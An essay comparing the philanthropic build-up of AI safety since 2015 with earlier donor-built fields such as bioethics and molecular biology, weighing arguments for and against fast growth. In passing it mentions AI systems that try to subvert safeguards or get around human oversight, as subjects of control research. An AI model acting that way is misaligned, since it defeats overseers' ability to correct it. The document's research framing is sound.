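# How fast AI safety was built, compared with earlier fields created by philanthropy

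## What it means to build a research field, and how its growth is measured

A research field is a community of people and organisations that work on shared problems with shared methods. It needs researchers, paid posts to keep them, courses and supervisors to train their successors, and journals or conferences where they can check one another's results. Most fields acquire these slowly, from universities and governments. Some get them from a patron, meaning a foundation or donor that supplies a large share of a young field's money. Field-building is spending meant to enlarge a field rather than to buy one particular result. It pays for fellowships, training, new centres, posts and conferences.

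AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, is a recent case. A small group of donors has paid for most of its growth since 2015. Many of them think AI may transform society soon, which would leave them little time to build the field. Most of the foundations behind earlier fields had no such deadline.

### What a field consists of

The James Irvine Foundation's *The Strong Field Framework* (2009), a guide for grantmakers by the consultancy Bridgespan, defines a field by a common goal and set of approaches. It lists five components of a strong field: a shared identity, standards of practice, a knowledge base, leadership with a base of support, and funding with favourable public policy. Because the guide deals with social programmes such as early education, it emphasises professional credentials and grassroots support more than a guide to research fields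 would.

Shared problems and methods are hard to observe directly, but co-authorship gives evidence of them. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, mapped co-authorship in nine fields, from cosmic strings to nanotechnology. Early on, each field's authors worked in small, separate clusters. At some point the clusters joined, and from then on chains of joint papers connected nearly all the authors. Bettencourt and Kaiser treat this as the moment when a topic becomes a field, because people can collaborate so widely only once they have questions, concepts and methods in common. No single number of authors marks that moment: it came at 114 authors for cosmological inflation, 915 for string theory and 6,285 for sustainability science.

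Their earlier work on the same question found that in almost every field studied, the number of co-authorship links grew faster than the number of authors, roughly as authors raised to a power between 1.05 and 1.38. With a power of 1.2, twice as many authors means about 2.3 times as many links. Cold fusion was an exception. Its power was about 1, so links per author stayed roughly constant as the field grew, a difference that a patron counting only authors would have missed.

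In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed a sociologist who had proposed a general theory of such movements with Neil Gross in 2005. They argued that a new movement does better when prominent scholars already have complaints about the prevailing approach, and when money, jobs and prestige are within reach. It also needs places where members can spend time with potential recruits, and a way of presenting its ideas that speaks to what established scholars care about. Frickel thinks ideas win when their champions organise support for them, and that it is largely a mistake to believe the best new ideas drive science. He and Gross offered their theory as a set of starting propositions from case studies, so it is far from a tested law, but it helps to show how a foundation's money can help build a field. A foundation can pay for jobs and for places to recruit.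 It can buy prestige only indirectly, for instance by putting a centre in a famous university, and it can hardly create discontent among leading scholars at all.

### What a patron can buy

Lawrence Frank surveyed American graduate programmes in social science for the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, a Rockefeller charity. He found that in 1923 the field had little teaching of research methods, very few dissertations with empirical evidence, no research fellowships and few places to publish. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Memorial then paid for fellowships, a research building at the University of Chicago, and full-time faculty and a better library at the London School of Economics. It also supported the Social Science Research Council, which scholars founded in 1923 to coordinate work across disciplines and which became a way of spotting talent. Most of this money went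 to institutions that were already strong, a policy that a Rockefeller colleague called "making the peaks higher". Every patron has to choose between strengthening a few good places and starting new ones.

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the largest funder of AI safety, studied such precedents early in its own programme. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods for building a young field, and that these methods often work. In academic research, they are workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and calls for proposals. Muehlhauser chose the cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016. Open Philanthropy had already begun to enlarge its AI grants when the report came out in August 2017, so the study came partly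 before the expansion and partly during it.

Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. He estimates that its early funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops, brought in visiting scholars and launched what soon became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of medical schools did.

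Donors' money may explain only part of the growth of bioethics. American doctors' associations had largely stopped making authoritative statements on ethics just as heart transplants and research scandals were forcing courts and government commissions to address the subject, and bioethicists were available to advise them. In Europe, where doctors kept control of medical ethics, bioethicists remained marginal. Muehlhauser's impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but that the donors were also lucky.

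The general finding therefore deserves some trust, but not much. It comes from a fairly quick reading of published histories, and historians are more likely to write about fields that took hold than about ones that vanished (though Muehlhauser did look at a couple that stayed small). The finding also doesn't address how quickly fields can be built. Required courses in medical ethics took about twelve years to become normal, and a method that takes that long may be of little use to a funder who expects to have only five years.

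### AI safety and the three earlier fields

Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, began supporting AI safety in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few philanthropists were involved in it then. The field includes technical research on AI systems themselves and non-technical work in policy, governance and advocacy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, so counting professorships or journals would miss much of it.

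People disagree about what counts as AI safety, and every count of the field depends on the definition used. The simplest definition includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that this definition is appealing but fits poorly with how the field's own researchers and organisations tend to talk. A narrower definition includes only work on severe harm from advanced AI, which is closer to what Open Philanthropy says it funds. A study of bias in hiring software would usually count only under the first definition. The narrower definition gives a smaller field, and it is the relevant one for comparing what these donors have built.

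American social science was already a set of university disciplines in the early 1920s, but it produced little empirical research. The Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial began supporting the field after Beardsley Ruml, a 27-year-old psychologist, became its director in 1922. The Rockefeller Foundation absorbed the Memorial's social science programme in 1929.

Molecular biology began as an attempt to study living things with the tools of physics and chemistry. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, Warren Weaver, a mathematician who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division, made it a funding priority from 1933, and the programme ran until 1951. The Rockefeller Archive Center notes that Weaver first called the field "vital essences", then "experimental biology", and coined "molecular biology" only in 1938, five years after the funding began.

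Area studies combine the language, history, politics and economics of one region of the world, such as the Soviet Union or Latin America. They spread through American universities after 1945 with money from the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Foundation, and from the 1950s the Ford Foundation was the largest funder. The federal government also became a major funder in 1958.

Most fields created by philanthropy took decades to build, but Ruml's programme lasted only about seven years. It could be that short because the universities and disciplines it funded already existed, and because the Rockefeller Foundation continued the funding afterwards.

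### Three measures and two formulas

These fields can be compared by their annual funding, the number of people working in them, and their founding rate, which is the number of new organisations or programmes started each year. The number of people is best expressed in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-time staff count as one.

Each measure can mislead. If a foundation records a five-year grant in the year it signs the agreement, funding appears to jump and then collapse, although the recipient spends at a steady pace. Counting staff at specialised organisations leaves out people who do the same work elsewhere and includes some who do other work. The founding rate gives a one-person start-up the same weight as an institute of fifty people and leaves out closures. It is also easy to misread, because it stays flat in a field that starts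 five organisations every year, even though the number of organisations keeps rising.

To compare periods of different length, one converts the change into an annual growth rate, the constant yearly percentage that leads from the starting size to the final size:

annual growth rate = (end / start)^(1 / years) − 1

A field that goes from 100 people to 259 in five years has grown by a factor of 2.59. The fifth root of 2.59 is about 1.21, so the rate is 21% a year. The doubling time follows from asking how many years of growth at that rate produce a factor of two. Taking logarithms of (1 + rate)^years = 2 gives

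doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 21% this is 0.693 / 0.191, or about 3.6 years.

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) fitted growth curves to publication records going back to the seventeenth century and found that science as a whole grew by 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. This figure is a rough benchmark for growth in people or money, because it measures the accumulated stock of publications, which can never shrink.

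Their results also show that an average growth rate can be misleading. In theory, limited money and talent should bend growth into an S-shape that flattens towards a ceiling. Over all publications, a single S-shaped curve fitted worse than plain exponential growth, but a model with different rates in different periods fitted far better than either. Similarly, the field that went from 100 people to 259 might have grown every year, or stayed the same size for four years and hired 159 people in the fifth. A small field may well also reach a ceiling while science as a whole keeps growing.

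Growth rates mislead even more when a field starts from a tiny base. If a field has 4 people at the start, 40 after five years and 80 after ten, it grew by 35% a year measured over the whole decade, but by only 15% a year measured from the fifth year. In the first five years it grew by 58% a year but added only 36 people, fewer than a field of 1,000 would add in one year at 4%. A young field's growth rate is worth little without the absolute numbers, and it is safer to measure from a date when the field already has more than a handful of members.

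A field's funding, workforce and number of organisations can grow at different rates. Funding equals the number of people multiplied by the average funding per person, so if funding grows by 40% a year and the number of people by 21%, funding per person grows by 1.40 / 1.21 − 1, or about 16% a year. That could mean higher salaries, more computing, new buildings or unspent grants, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which. Similarly, if the number of organisations grows by 30% a year and the number of people by 21%, the average organisation shrinks by about 7% a year.

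I expect such gaps because a donor can triple a budget at one meeting, and two people can found an organisation in a month, but a researcher takes years to train. In a field that grows very fast, funding will probably grow faster than the number of people working in it, and that number will probably grow faster than the number of experienced people.

### Timelines and the question of a deadline

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until transformative AI arrives, meaning AI able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. "Short" timelines usually mean within a few years. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, which Berger and Oehlsen say felt very bold at the time. When they wrote in 2025, the median forecast on the public forecasting site Metaculus for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches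 people across most intellectual tasks, was June 2033. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a minimum probability and the second is the midpoint of forecasts for a different event. But the eight years from 2025 to 2033 are a useful period to try in the formulas. Over eight years, a field of 1,000 people would grow to about 4,600 at 21% a year, or to about 1,400 at the historical pace of science as a whole.

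Eight years is also short by the standards of ordinary philanthropy. *Field Building on Multiple Timescales* (Nothmann, Farnham and Slobig, 2026) allows three to seven years for medium-term work, such as deepening a field's knowledge base and building its infrastructure, and long-term work comes after that. One of its examples is the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's campaign against smoking, which began in the early 1990s with policy analysis and state coalitions. Five years later, teenage smoking had risen. The foundation widened its approach and helped launch a national campaign, and youth smoking has since fallen by 94% from its 1996 level, though many other things contributed. The foundation had time to learn that its first strategy was insufficient and to try another. If advanced AI arrives soon, a funder of AI safety might have only five years and no time for a second strategy.

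Berger and Oehlsen accept the time pressure and conclude that the field must grow rapidly, because society has to meet the challenges of AI "on a deadline". The comparison with earlier fields bears on whether that conclusion follows. A possible deadline may justify trying to build in ten years what other patrons built over decades. It may also undermine the attempt, either because a field built so quickly does worse work or because its new researchers would arrive too late to help.

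## The case for building AI safety fast

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, is the clearest case for speed by the people paying for it. Its author, Emily Oehlsen, had by then led the funder's grantmaking in both areas for 18 months. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and the world is not ready for it.
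2. Organisations need calendar time to expand, hire and make plans.
3. Money they receive today is therefore worth more than the same money in two years.
4. Most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer.

Oehlsen concludes that the funder should give far more now and decide faster. She remains uncertain about her timelines, but they have shortened because of rapid progress in AI, its growing ability to write software with little supervision, the revenue of the leading AI companies and her daily use of their products.

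Alexander Berger, the chief executive, was more sceptical at first. He spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and wellbeing, and he admits in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that for several years he half expected AI progress to slow down. It didn't, and people with short timelines predicted better than he did. His testimony is worth something because he changed his mind, though he also notes that extrapolating from recent growth can drive bubbles.

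Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that companies, governments and nonprofits have built very little of the infrastructure they need to be ready for AI. Berger argues that donors should build some of it before governments are ready to regulate. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, quotes him as saying that regulators could later hire the experts philanthropy has trained.

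The best evidence for the calendar-time premise is the history of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Coefficient Giving first funded it in 2019, with $250,000, when some students were running it as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. A donor who arrived in 2025 could not have bought those years of experience. But the funder chose this example after MATS had succeeded, so it is little evidence of how often small early grants lead to successful programmes.

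Oehlsen presents the calendar-time argument as part of a second reason for speed. OpenAI's foundation and staff of AI companies may soon give away very large sums, and she wants enough good organisations to exist by then to use the money well. This reason applies to any cause the new donors might support, so Coefficient Giving is also expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, where the work has no AI deadline.

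### What speed means in practice

The funder's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit launched the month before. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, leads it. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its founders want to find principled reasons to trust a very powerful system before anyone trains it. They hope to do this by combining mathematical theory with experiments and automating much of the research.

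The founders had planned to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base and that the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts the sum at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit.

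Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The founders chose one large organisation partly because they think superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, might be only a few years away. Separate groups that share ideas every six months would have time for very few exchanges before then. A large organisation can also afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their most advanced models. The founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are already scarce, and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting them without training beginners.

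Coefficient Giving was even faster to fund Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026. It approved an initial $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Hemmadi (2026) reports that the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, with Tsimerman as scientific director, will develop methods for quantifying the risks of AI.

Such decisions became possible after the funder shortened its investigations and removed layers of approval. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff also encourage organisations they trust to ask for more money, including for computing and for salaries competitive with industry. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even when those systems try to subvert safeguards, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks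 AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four years.

Where no suitable organisation exists, Coefficient Giving tries to create one. Its *Project Tailwind* is a public call for founders, backed by talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for successful referrals. It compares AI with aviation, which has accident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors. It seeks founders who care more about solving AI safety problems than about profit, and Oehlsen thinks many such people now work at the leading AI companies.

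Muehlhauser describes a method of finding a gap, headhunting a founder and helping that person start quickly. His team turned to this method as they came to expect advanced AI sooner, because they had never received good applications for many important projects. It takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and the team had to close an open call for proposals to make time for it.

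Last year Claire Zabel started a team to work out what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams are organised by subject and plan for a range of timelines, so the funder is not planning only for a short one.

Oehlsen says the aim isn't to move money, and that Coefficient Giving will keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, so it can concentrate on its most important bets. When the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million, Muehlhauser answered that a group may do good with more money and still fall short of the return the funder requires. Oehlsen treats the rising totals only as a sign that her staff are finding more opportunities. The totals are an imperfect sign of that, because a funder that asks grantees for bigger plans creates some of the demand it then meets.

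Growth has also been faster than planned. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, and said he would put longer-term growth ahead of immediate growth if the two conflicted. By September the funder was on course to roughly triple its AI giving.

### The admission that it had been too slow

Some of this hurry is an attempt to make up for lost time. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that the organisation had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, that this rate was "too slow", and that "we're now playing catchup". He attributed the delay mainly to difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and disappointing results from earlier technical grants.

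Berger thinks he and his colleagues took too long to see that better AI had changed what such grants could achieve. Researchers could now test real systems for long-predicted dangers, such as attempts to get around human oversight, and try out remedies. According to Coefficient Giving, by early 2025 technical safety was no longer short of useful lines of research and was limited mainly by money and people.

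This is a funder's judgement in hindsight. Nobody knows what another $50 million would have achieved in 2024, and Berger added that it remained to be seen how the expansion would turn out. He regrets misjudging how productive the research had become, rather than misjudging the deadline. That is a good reason to spend more once research becomes productive, whatever one's timelines, but a weaker reason for fast growth in general, since the same reasoning suggests that a much larger technical programme in 2018 might have achieved rather little.

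### Is the field too small?

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, makes a broader complaint about slowness in *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025). He argues that the field gives more status and pay to researchers than to people who start organisations, although one good founder can create jobs for many researchers. He adds that funders have made this worse by holding back young organisations, sometimes deliberately. An influential 2022 memo warned that mass recruitment would dilute the field's quality, but Kidd notes that the leading AI companies then kept growing two- or threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

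Kidd wants the AI safety field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. Applications to mentor at MATS are rising by 50% a year, but by Kidd's figures the number of working researchers is rising by only 25%. At that rate the field would be about six times larger after eight years, short of even the lower target. If AI companies only doubled in size each year, the field would still shrink relative to them by more than a third annually.

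Kidd responds to the worry about dilution by arguing that training programmes and funders can keep their standards high however many people apply, and can cut grants as a last resort. Kidd also expects the larger field to achieve more in total, even if the average researcher became weaker.

Kidd describes the essay as "a lot of hot takes" and declares a conflict of interest. Oliver Habryka, an experienced grantmaker, replied that anyone who merely wants a bigger field can send people to the large existing organisations. He would rather new ones were led by people who understand the underlying problems well. Another reply pointed out that founders must keep making hard judgements without a mentor and often without clear feedback, so most should first gain experience in the field. Both objections are to encouraging just anyone to found an organisation, so they don't rule out backing someone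 like Irving. Kidd had asked funders to issue calls specifically for new organisations, and Project Tailwind is now such a call.

Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called investment in safety roles a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Resolution's founders think the gap in capital between nonprofits and AI companies has long hampered the field. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate change received about 20 times as much philanthropic funding as AI safety.

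Such ratios show that the field is small, but not how large it should be. Accident investigators don't need the budget of an aircraft manufacturer. But some safety research requires costly computing and people whom AI companies also want to hire, and the industry's growth makes useful research of this kind more expensive.

### Which premises need a short deadline

Money is worth more now than in two years on almost any timeline, but how much more depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose a new organisation needs one year to hire and then works at a steady pace until that point. If transformative AI arrives in four years, an organisation founded today will do three years of work, and one founded two years later will do only one. If it arrives in 20 years, the figures are 19 and 17. Starting two years earlier therefore triples the work on the four-year timeline but adds only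 about 12% on the 20-year one. A funder might reasonably accept that smaller loss in exchange for two more years to find a better founder or a better idea.

The claim that most of the work is worth doing on long timelines is therefore weaker than it sounds. Public data on AI progress would be useful on short or long timelines, but that doesn't settle whether Epoch should triple its capacity now or over six years. Resolution's design depends more on the deadline, because separate groups that exchange ideas twice a year would do well enough if they had 20 years.

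Quick decisions are easier to defend because, whatever the state of AI, a good founder may take another job while a committee deliberates. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, describes two researchers who left a major AI company and started an organisation with a grant. Both had other offers, and the grantmaker thinks a slower process would probably have lost them. The example supports the 12-day approval, but not necessarily a much larger annual budget.

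The case for growing in expectation of new donations also depends on timelines, because the size of those donations depends on how AI develops. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that the field's existing donors are heavily exposed to AI too. Such a crash would probably coincide with slower AI progress, so timelines would lengthen as the money shrank. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might be fine, because safety funding would matter less in that world. Organisations that had hired in expectation of the money would still have to make cuts.

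Even a modest chance that AI will arrive soon could justify building the field fast. If AI arrives soon, a funder that moved slowly will have missed most of the work it could have paid for. If AI arrives much later, a funder that moved fast will have spent some money less well than it might have. This argument assumes that growing so quickly does the field no lasting harm. Such harm would matter most if AI arrives late, because the field would still have decades of work to do.

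## The case that fast growth harms a young field

Critics of rapid field-building describe four kinds of lasting harm. Newcomers may outnumber the people able to teach them and drift towards easy problems. Quick hiring may multiply whatever research is in fashion. The whole field may adopt one funder's judgement. Established scientists may shut out a field that grows before winning them over. Slower growth would directly reduce only the first harm. The second depends partly on speed, and the last two depend mostly on how funders give money and how a field presents itself.

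### Too few teachers

The faster a field grows, the fewer experienced people it has for each newcomer. If nobody ever left, a field growing at 25% a year, Ryan Kidd's figure for working AI safety researchers, would have 36% of its people with less than two years in the field. At 78% a year, the fastest growth he hopes for, the share would be 68%, or about two newcomers for every more experienced person. At 4% a year, the rate for science as a whole, it would be 8%.

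John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most alignment researchers already work on the wrong problems. He compares them to a drunk man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He explains how this happens with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue with each other, and produces some small results. He feels he is making progress and funders keep paying him, although in Wentworth's view he is no closer to solving any problem that matters for human survival. Over time, people like Alice leave and the field is left with people like Bob. Wentworth adds that many people flinch from a problem when they see no way to start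 on it, and then rationalize working on an easier version.

Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. In his view, the main route into alignment had been university clubs for effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and these clubs brought in fairly ordinary science students. He thinks the hard problems require roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that no training programme can replace years of study.

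This argument is more about selection than speed. A field that admitted only ten newcomers a year would still lose Alice and keep Bob if its funders rewarded visible results. Fast growth makes the problem worse mainly by making supervision scarcer. An experienced mentor might have told Alice that months without results are normal on a hard problem, but fewer newcomers have such a mentor in a fast-growing field.

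The evidence is also thin. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on easy problems instead of the important ones, and refers doubters to other essays. He seems to have been wrong about recruitment, at least at the mentoring programme MATS. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, someone from MATS replied that only about 20% of recent fellows were undergraduates and about half were working professionals. Student groups came sixth among the main sources of applicants. A newcomer to AI safety may therefore have ten years' experience in something useful, which the arithmetic above does not account for.

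Easy problems may also be the right ones to start with. A later reviewer of the essay thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible choice of solvable problems. Muehlhauser gives the example of law and economics, which began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Douglas Baird, later dean of its law school, recalled that early work was "just like knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat". He says he got tenure for pointing out, in bankruptcy law, that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. But economists had already done the hard part of that work, and it isn't clear that AI safety can borrow as much from another field.

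The best reply to the worry about dilution is that a larger field also attracts better people. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman would probably not have joined a field with a few dozen members and hardly any jobs. Even Wentworth wants more recruits, preferably physicists. One physics PhD student who replied to his essay to ask how to help needed more options, having found only the possibility of applying to MATS, which seemed likely to lead to streetlight research.

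Short grants cause some of the drift, and a funder can lengthen them without slowing the field's growth. An early-career researcher described pressure to keep producing papers because short grants required visible progress. The commenter from MATS agreed that some fellows should have a year or two to explore without having to apply for another six months of funding.

### The same agenda, many times over

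Adam Shimi worried more about newcomers' similarity than their quality. His Conjecture essay, *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), is about the people who work out how to frame the alignment problem. Almost every attempt to train more of them relied on mentoring by existing researchers, so newcomers picked up their mentors' assumptions along with their skills. He called MATS an accelerated PhD, good at producing more researchers for established agendas. None of those agendas looked to him like a full solution, so he wanted more varied ones.

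In the autumn of 2022, Shimi tried an alternative at Conjecture, an AI safety company, with a three-month programme for five people called Refine. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study, then ten weeks proposing ideas, which a mentor with no agenda of his own criticised. Five established researchers, including Wentworth, agreed to judge some of the results.

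Refine ran only one cohort. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* explains that pursuing the original aim properly would have taken more effort, and that MATS was doing "a great job" of scaling up conceptual research. A critic of the mentoring model ended up praising its main example, but one cohort of five people is too small a sample to settle whether the model narrows a field.

A narrow field does most damage if it settles on the wrong approach. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment did this. From about 2015, when OpenAI began and Open Philanthropy became active, researchers moved from theory towards experiments with real AI systems. At OpenAI, people motivated by safety helped develop a method in which humans rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Some of them also worked on the direct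 predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo thinks such work greatly accelerated AI. Paul Christiano, a leading figure in that work, doubts that the method mattered much to ChatGPT's success. If Ngo is right, a patron who had tripled the size of the field in 2018 might also have tripled the damage. But he blames self-serving reasoning and a reluctance to criticise powerful people, which can also occur in a field that hires slowly.

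Some evidence suggests that size alone makes a field rigid. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades* summarises a study by Chu and Evans, who analysed 90 million papers and found that as the amount of research in a field rose, new papers had more trouble getting noticed and established ideas became harder to challenge. This would affect any large field, however slowly it had grown, and AI safety is probably still too small for it to matter much.

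Small fields get stuck too. One commenter on Wentworth's essay criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a pioneer of alignment research, for groupthink, favouring its founders' ideas and neglecting earlier research, despite being grateful for its past support. Another commenter thought the community's worst mistake was waiting too long to experiment with real models. An early step in the shift towards such experiments was a paper whose lead author, Dario Amodei, was still new to the field, according to Ngo. Newcomers can bring the variety Shimi wanted.

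EA Forum's *Value of movement growth* warns that rapid growth may bring in many people with particular interests, who gradually reorient the movement around those interests. This is nearly the opposite of Shimi's worry. Newcomers probably absorb the existing agendas when there are enough mentors for them, and are more likely to bring their own when there are too few.

Speed matters here because a funder that has to grant a large sum this year can only choose among research agendas that already exist. A fast-growing funder can still reserve part of its money for unfashionable work, or pay people to look for new approaches before they have results.

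### One donor's judgement

In late 2024, more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to Todd (2024) in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. Good Ventures gives on the advice of what is now Coefficient Giving. Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, added that the groups it supports often get about 80% of their money from one donor. If that donor left such a group, its other donors would have to give five times as much to keep it the same size.

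Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, outreach to high schools, and organisations from the rationality community such as MIRI. Todd guessed that groups in the categories it avoided could compete for only about a quarter of the philanthropic money. He had recently advised another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and estimated that these groups faced a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than usual in its latest round. Good Ventures may have been right about all of them, but a group it wrongly rejects has few other funders to ask, so nobody is likely to correct the mistake.

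These estimates are two years old and come from one insider, Todd, who thought that funding had failed to keep up with the field and urged other donors to give. He did not offer them as a reason to grow more slowly. How concentrated a field's funding is also differs from how fast the field grows. A field could get 80% of its money from a single patron for thirty years, or triple in two years on money from twenty donors.

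Fast growth can make the concentration of funding worse. If one funder provides half the money and triples its giving while other donors give the same amount as before, its share rises to 75%. Coefficient Giving is on course to roughly triple its giving this year, so other donors would need to do the same to keep their share. Its quicker approvals also leave fewer people able to object.

New donors are the obvious remedy, and Todd expected them to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. There are some signs of this. FAR.AI, a technical safety research nonprofit, received funding commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. But FAR.AI was not among the groups Good Ventures had dropped. New donors also protect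 a field from one donor's mistakes only if they sometimes disagree with that donor, which is harder to measure than the number of donors.

### Shut out by neighbouring scientists

Muehlhauser's case studies include two fields that barely grew for decades, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that doctors in the far future can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building almost anything atom by atom with tiny machines. Advocates led by Eric Drexler have promoted it since the mid-1980s.

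Both groups of advocates promoted their ideas to the public before doing much technical work, and got plenty of press coverage. This irritated scientists in the nearest established fields, cryobiology and chemistry, who saw ideas with no convincing evidence getting more attention than their own research. Some wrongly suspected that the attention had brought the advocates a lot of money. The advocates also wrote dismissively about these fields, which were their most natural source of recruits and funding.

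The scientists then worked to keep cryonicists out. Muehlhauser's details on cryonics come from a cryonicist who, he warns, may be biased. By this account, cryobiologists kept calling cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists' professional societies denied promotion to members with links to cryonics, asked some to resign, and changed their bylaws to bar new members who had such links. Cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. Cryobiologists also wrote to California's board of funeral directors and embalmers, urging it to investigate cryonicists and shut them down.

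Philanthropists kept cryonics and Drexler's nanotechnology going, but did little more for them. Between the 1960s and 2015, cryonics companies preserved only about 250 people. When the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative, it largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. The word "nanotechnology" now refers mostly to that work rather than to Drexler's.

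Muehlhauser is very unsure how much the quarrels mattered. Both fields may have stayed small just because reviving frozen people and building with molecular machines looked infeasible. Neither field hired quickly, so these cases are weak evidence about the effects of fast growth. The advocates may have erred by seeking publicity before they had results and by insulting the people best placed to help them. A patron in a hurry might be tempted to do the same, because a media campaign can be finished years sooner than good research.

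Other fields did well even though their members offended people in neighbouring fields. Bioethicists annoyed many doctors, but American courts and government commissions wanted their advice. Baird recalled that law and economics scholars such as Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then publish articles explaining why everyone in that field was wrong. A young field can apparently survive hostility if its results are strong or if people with authority outside the hostile group want its help.

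AI safety is in a much better position than cryonics ever was. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The British government has an AI Security Institute. Established scientists are now unlikely to reject the whole field, although they may still look down on parts of it. The field may be more vulnerable in politics. American laws usually need some support from both parties, so the loss of funding for Republican-leaning think tanks could harm the field more than a quarrel with academics would.

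### When faster growth backfires

*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) offers a way to weigh such losses against the benefits of speed. It is mainly about effective altruism, but its model applies to other movements too. The model describes each person by how much they know about a movement and how favourably they see it, or would see it if they knew more. Publicity increases awareness. Advocacy, as Cotton-Barratt uses the term, reaches fewer people but improves their opinion.

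If a movement will eventually reach a certain size whatever anyone does, extra recruits simply bring that moment forward:

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

If a movement of 10,000 people gains 10 a day and will end up with 100,000, ten extra recruits bring its later growth forward by a day. That adds 90,000 days of work, or about 250 years, so each recruit is worth about 25 years of work. This is a strong argument for growing fast.

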